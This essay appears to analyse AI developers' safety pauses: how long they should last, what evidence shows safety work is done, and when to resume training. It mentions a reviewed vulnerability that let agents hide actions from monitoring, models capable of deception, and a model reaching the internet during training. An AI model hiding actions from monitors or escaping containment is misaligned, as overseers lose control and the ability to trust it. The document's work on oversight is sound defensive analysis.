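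Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's price can't show what investors thought of the delay, because the announcement came with much else. Still, they evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster, which should encourage other developers to try a short one. But because the delay did Anthropic little harm, it is only weak evidence that the company would accept a much more harmful one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

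Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of ground to OpenAI, because OpenAI had also lost several weeks that autumn, as one of StanislavKrym's readers noted. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which would be right if OpenAI had been going at full speed.

Neither company has yet continued a pause after a rival released a clearly better model, or paused for longer than its lead. Nor has either voluntarily stopped selling its main products. Anthropic withdrew two models in June, but only because the government ordered it to.

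### Fourteen days or ninety

During Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff may still use the new model for safety and security, though some of that work also helps capabilities. For example, a tool that spots faults in a training run makes the run safer and saves chips.

The wait sets the company back by only about three days if the new model would make research 1.3 times as fast, and by seven if it would double the speed. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would allow much more testing. The table compares these waits with how long some checks have taken.

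| Check | Time taken | Fits in 14 days? | Fits in 60 days? | Fits in 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacks on its filters | A day or two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside comments on a Risk Report | Up to 30 days | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| Bounties for getting past the filters | Weeks or months | Unlikely | Perhaps | Probably |
| METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | 78 days | No | No | Yes |
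| Laboratory studies of biological risk | Longer than the gap between some models | No | Unlikely | Perhaps |

Fourteen days is enough for automated tests but too short for most outside reviews, and it leaves little time to fix anything. Suppose a set of tests takes five days and repairing a fault takes seven. Testing, repairing and testing again would take 17 days. A 60-day wait allows four repairs, each followed by a new test, and a 90-day wait allows seven.

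Developers could complete more checks during a wait if they started testing the model before its training ended, and evaluators who already work inside the company would lose less time getting started. Anthropic could also use the first few waits to measure how long its checks take, and publish the results. Lawmakers could then use that evidence to choose between 14 days and 90.

### What to do with the extra time

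In September Amodei wrote that the question about any pause had always been "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought nobody had a good answer in 2023. Models then were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, whereas current models do all three. He compared studying those dangers in the 2023 models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

The 2023 open letter calling for a pause proposed six months in which developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. None of that work required a model capable of deception. Companies and governments could have spent some of the years since training more evaluators and deciding what those evaluators should check. Amodei's argument is convincing for alignment experiments, but much weaker for security, inspection and law.

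His argument could also justify waiting indefinitely. Researchers will presumably learn more from the models of 2028 than from today's, so a developer could always say that a pause would be more useful after one more generation. To avoid this, a developer can list research questions it could answer using its existing models, and pause when it has enough of them to fill the pause.

A more basic doubt, which Mowshowitz shares, is whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Developers can partly test this during a pause by developing a remedy for deception using only a model from a year ago, then applying it unchanged to each newer model. If it fails on the newest, they learn this before training a stronger one. Success on all of them would be encouraging, but the remedy could still fail on the next model.

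### Showing that the work is finished

Liu reports that when OpenAI said in August that it had strengthened its own defences and tested them with attacks, some people online asked what evidence would let anyone else confirm this. Others wondered whether developers would start using safety pauses to explain away disappointing training runs. From outside, a real safety pause and an excuse for a disappointing run look much the same. OpenAI promised a technical report within weeks, but a company can do better by deciding before the pause starts what evidence it will provide.

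| Use of the time | Evidence that it is finished |
|---|---|
| Repairing an alignment failure | The model does at least as well as its predecessor on new tests that its trainers haven't seen |
| Protecting the weights | An outside team with a month and a generous budget fails to steal a decoy file stored in the same way |
| Monitoring agents | The system catches harmful actions that evaluators have secretly planted |
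| Closing gaps that outsiders found | The people who found them try again and fail |
| Outside review | The reviewers publish their conclusions and say whether they saw everything they asked for |

A count of repairs, such as Anthropic's 18,000, is a poor measure because it doesn't show how many problems are left. Two teams searching separately can give a rough estimate. Suppose one finds 100 problems, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 100, or 40%, so its 80 are probably about 40% of the total. That gives

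100 × 80 / 40 = 200

problems. The teams have found 140 different ones, so about 60 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the problems that are hardest to find.

Monitoring is easier to measure. OpenAI's new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and Liu reports that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If evaluators secretly plant 200 harmful actions and the system catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1.5% of such actions, because a system that missed 1.5% would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 200. But evaluators can plant only the tricks they have thought of, and agents may find others.

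The easiest way to check a repair is probably to ask the people who found the gap to test it again. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Reuters reported that on October 22, three weeks after training resumed, the reviewers said they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI could have required their confirmation before restarting training.

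### Resuming on a date or at a standard

A pause can end on a fixed date, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does, or when the developer has met a standard. OpenAI set itself a standard in September, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon reported.

A fixed date is easy to check, and staff, investors and rivals can plan around it. But the date may arrive before the work is finished. If Alder stops for six weeks to secure its weights and the outside team steals the decoy file in week five, a plan with only a date still lets Alder start training a week later. Rivals who know the date could also wait for the pause to end.

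A standard ties the restart to safety, which is the point of stopping, but it can fail in more ways. It may be too vague to check, like OpenAI's, which depended on how confident the company felt. It may be impossible to meet, so the pause never ends and managers will be tempted to lower the standard. The developer may also wrongly believe it has met the standard. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 after strengthening its safeguards, but had to stop again before the end of September because a model had reached the internet.

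Repeated testing makes this last mistake more likely. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer makes a small change each week and tries again, the chance that the model passes at least once in six weeks is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%,

even if none of the changes helped. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts, use new questions each time, and require a second pass before it resumes.

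Anthropic's delay combines the two approaches. It lasts at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January. The six-week minimum gives staff no reason to rush, and the safety standard prevents an automatic restart. But Anthropic has not published the standard, so if training begins in January, outsiders will know only that the company judged its progress satisfactory.

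A better plan would also specify what happens if nobody can agree. Under Alder's plan, training stays stopped until outside testers approve restarting it, and the board must choose a further exit if three months pass without approval. If training resumed unless someone objected, a tester who didn't object because they were ill or had seen only half the evidence would in effect have approved it.

Alder could also restart in stages. It could begin with a small training run that has no internet access, then start the largest run, then let staff use the new model for research, and release it last. OpenAI did part of this when it resumed in October, having barred internet access for frontier training. If Alder's agents broke out again during the first stage, Alder would have to stop only a small run and would not yet have a more capable model to protect.
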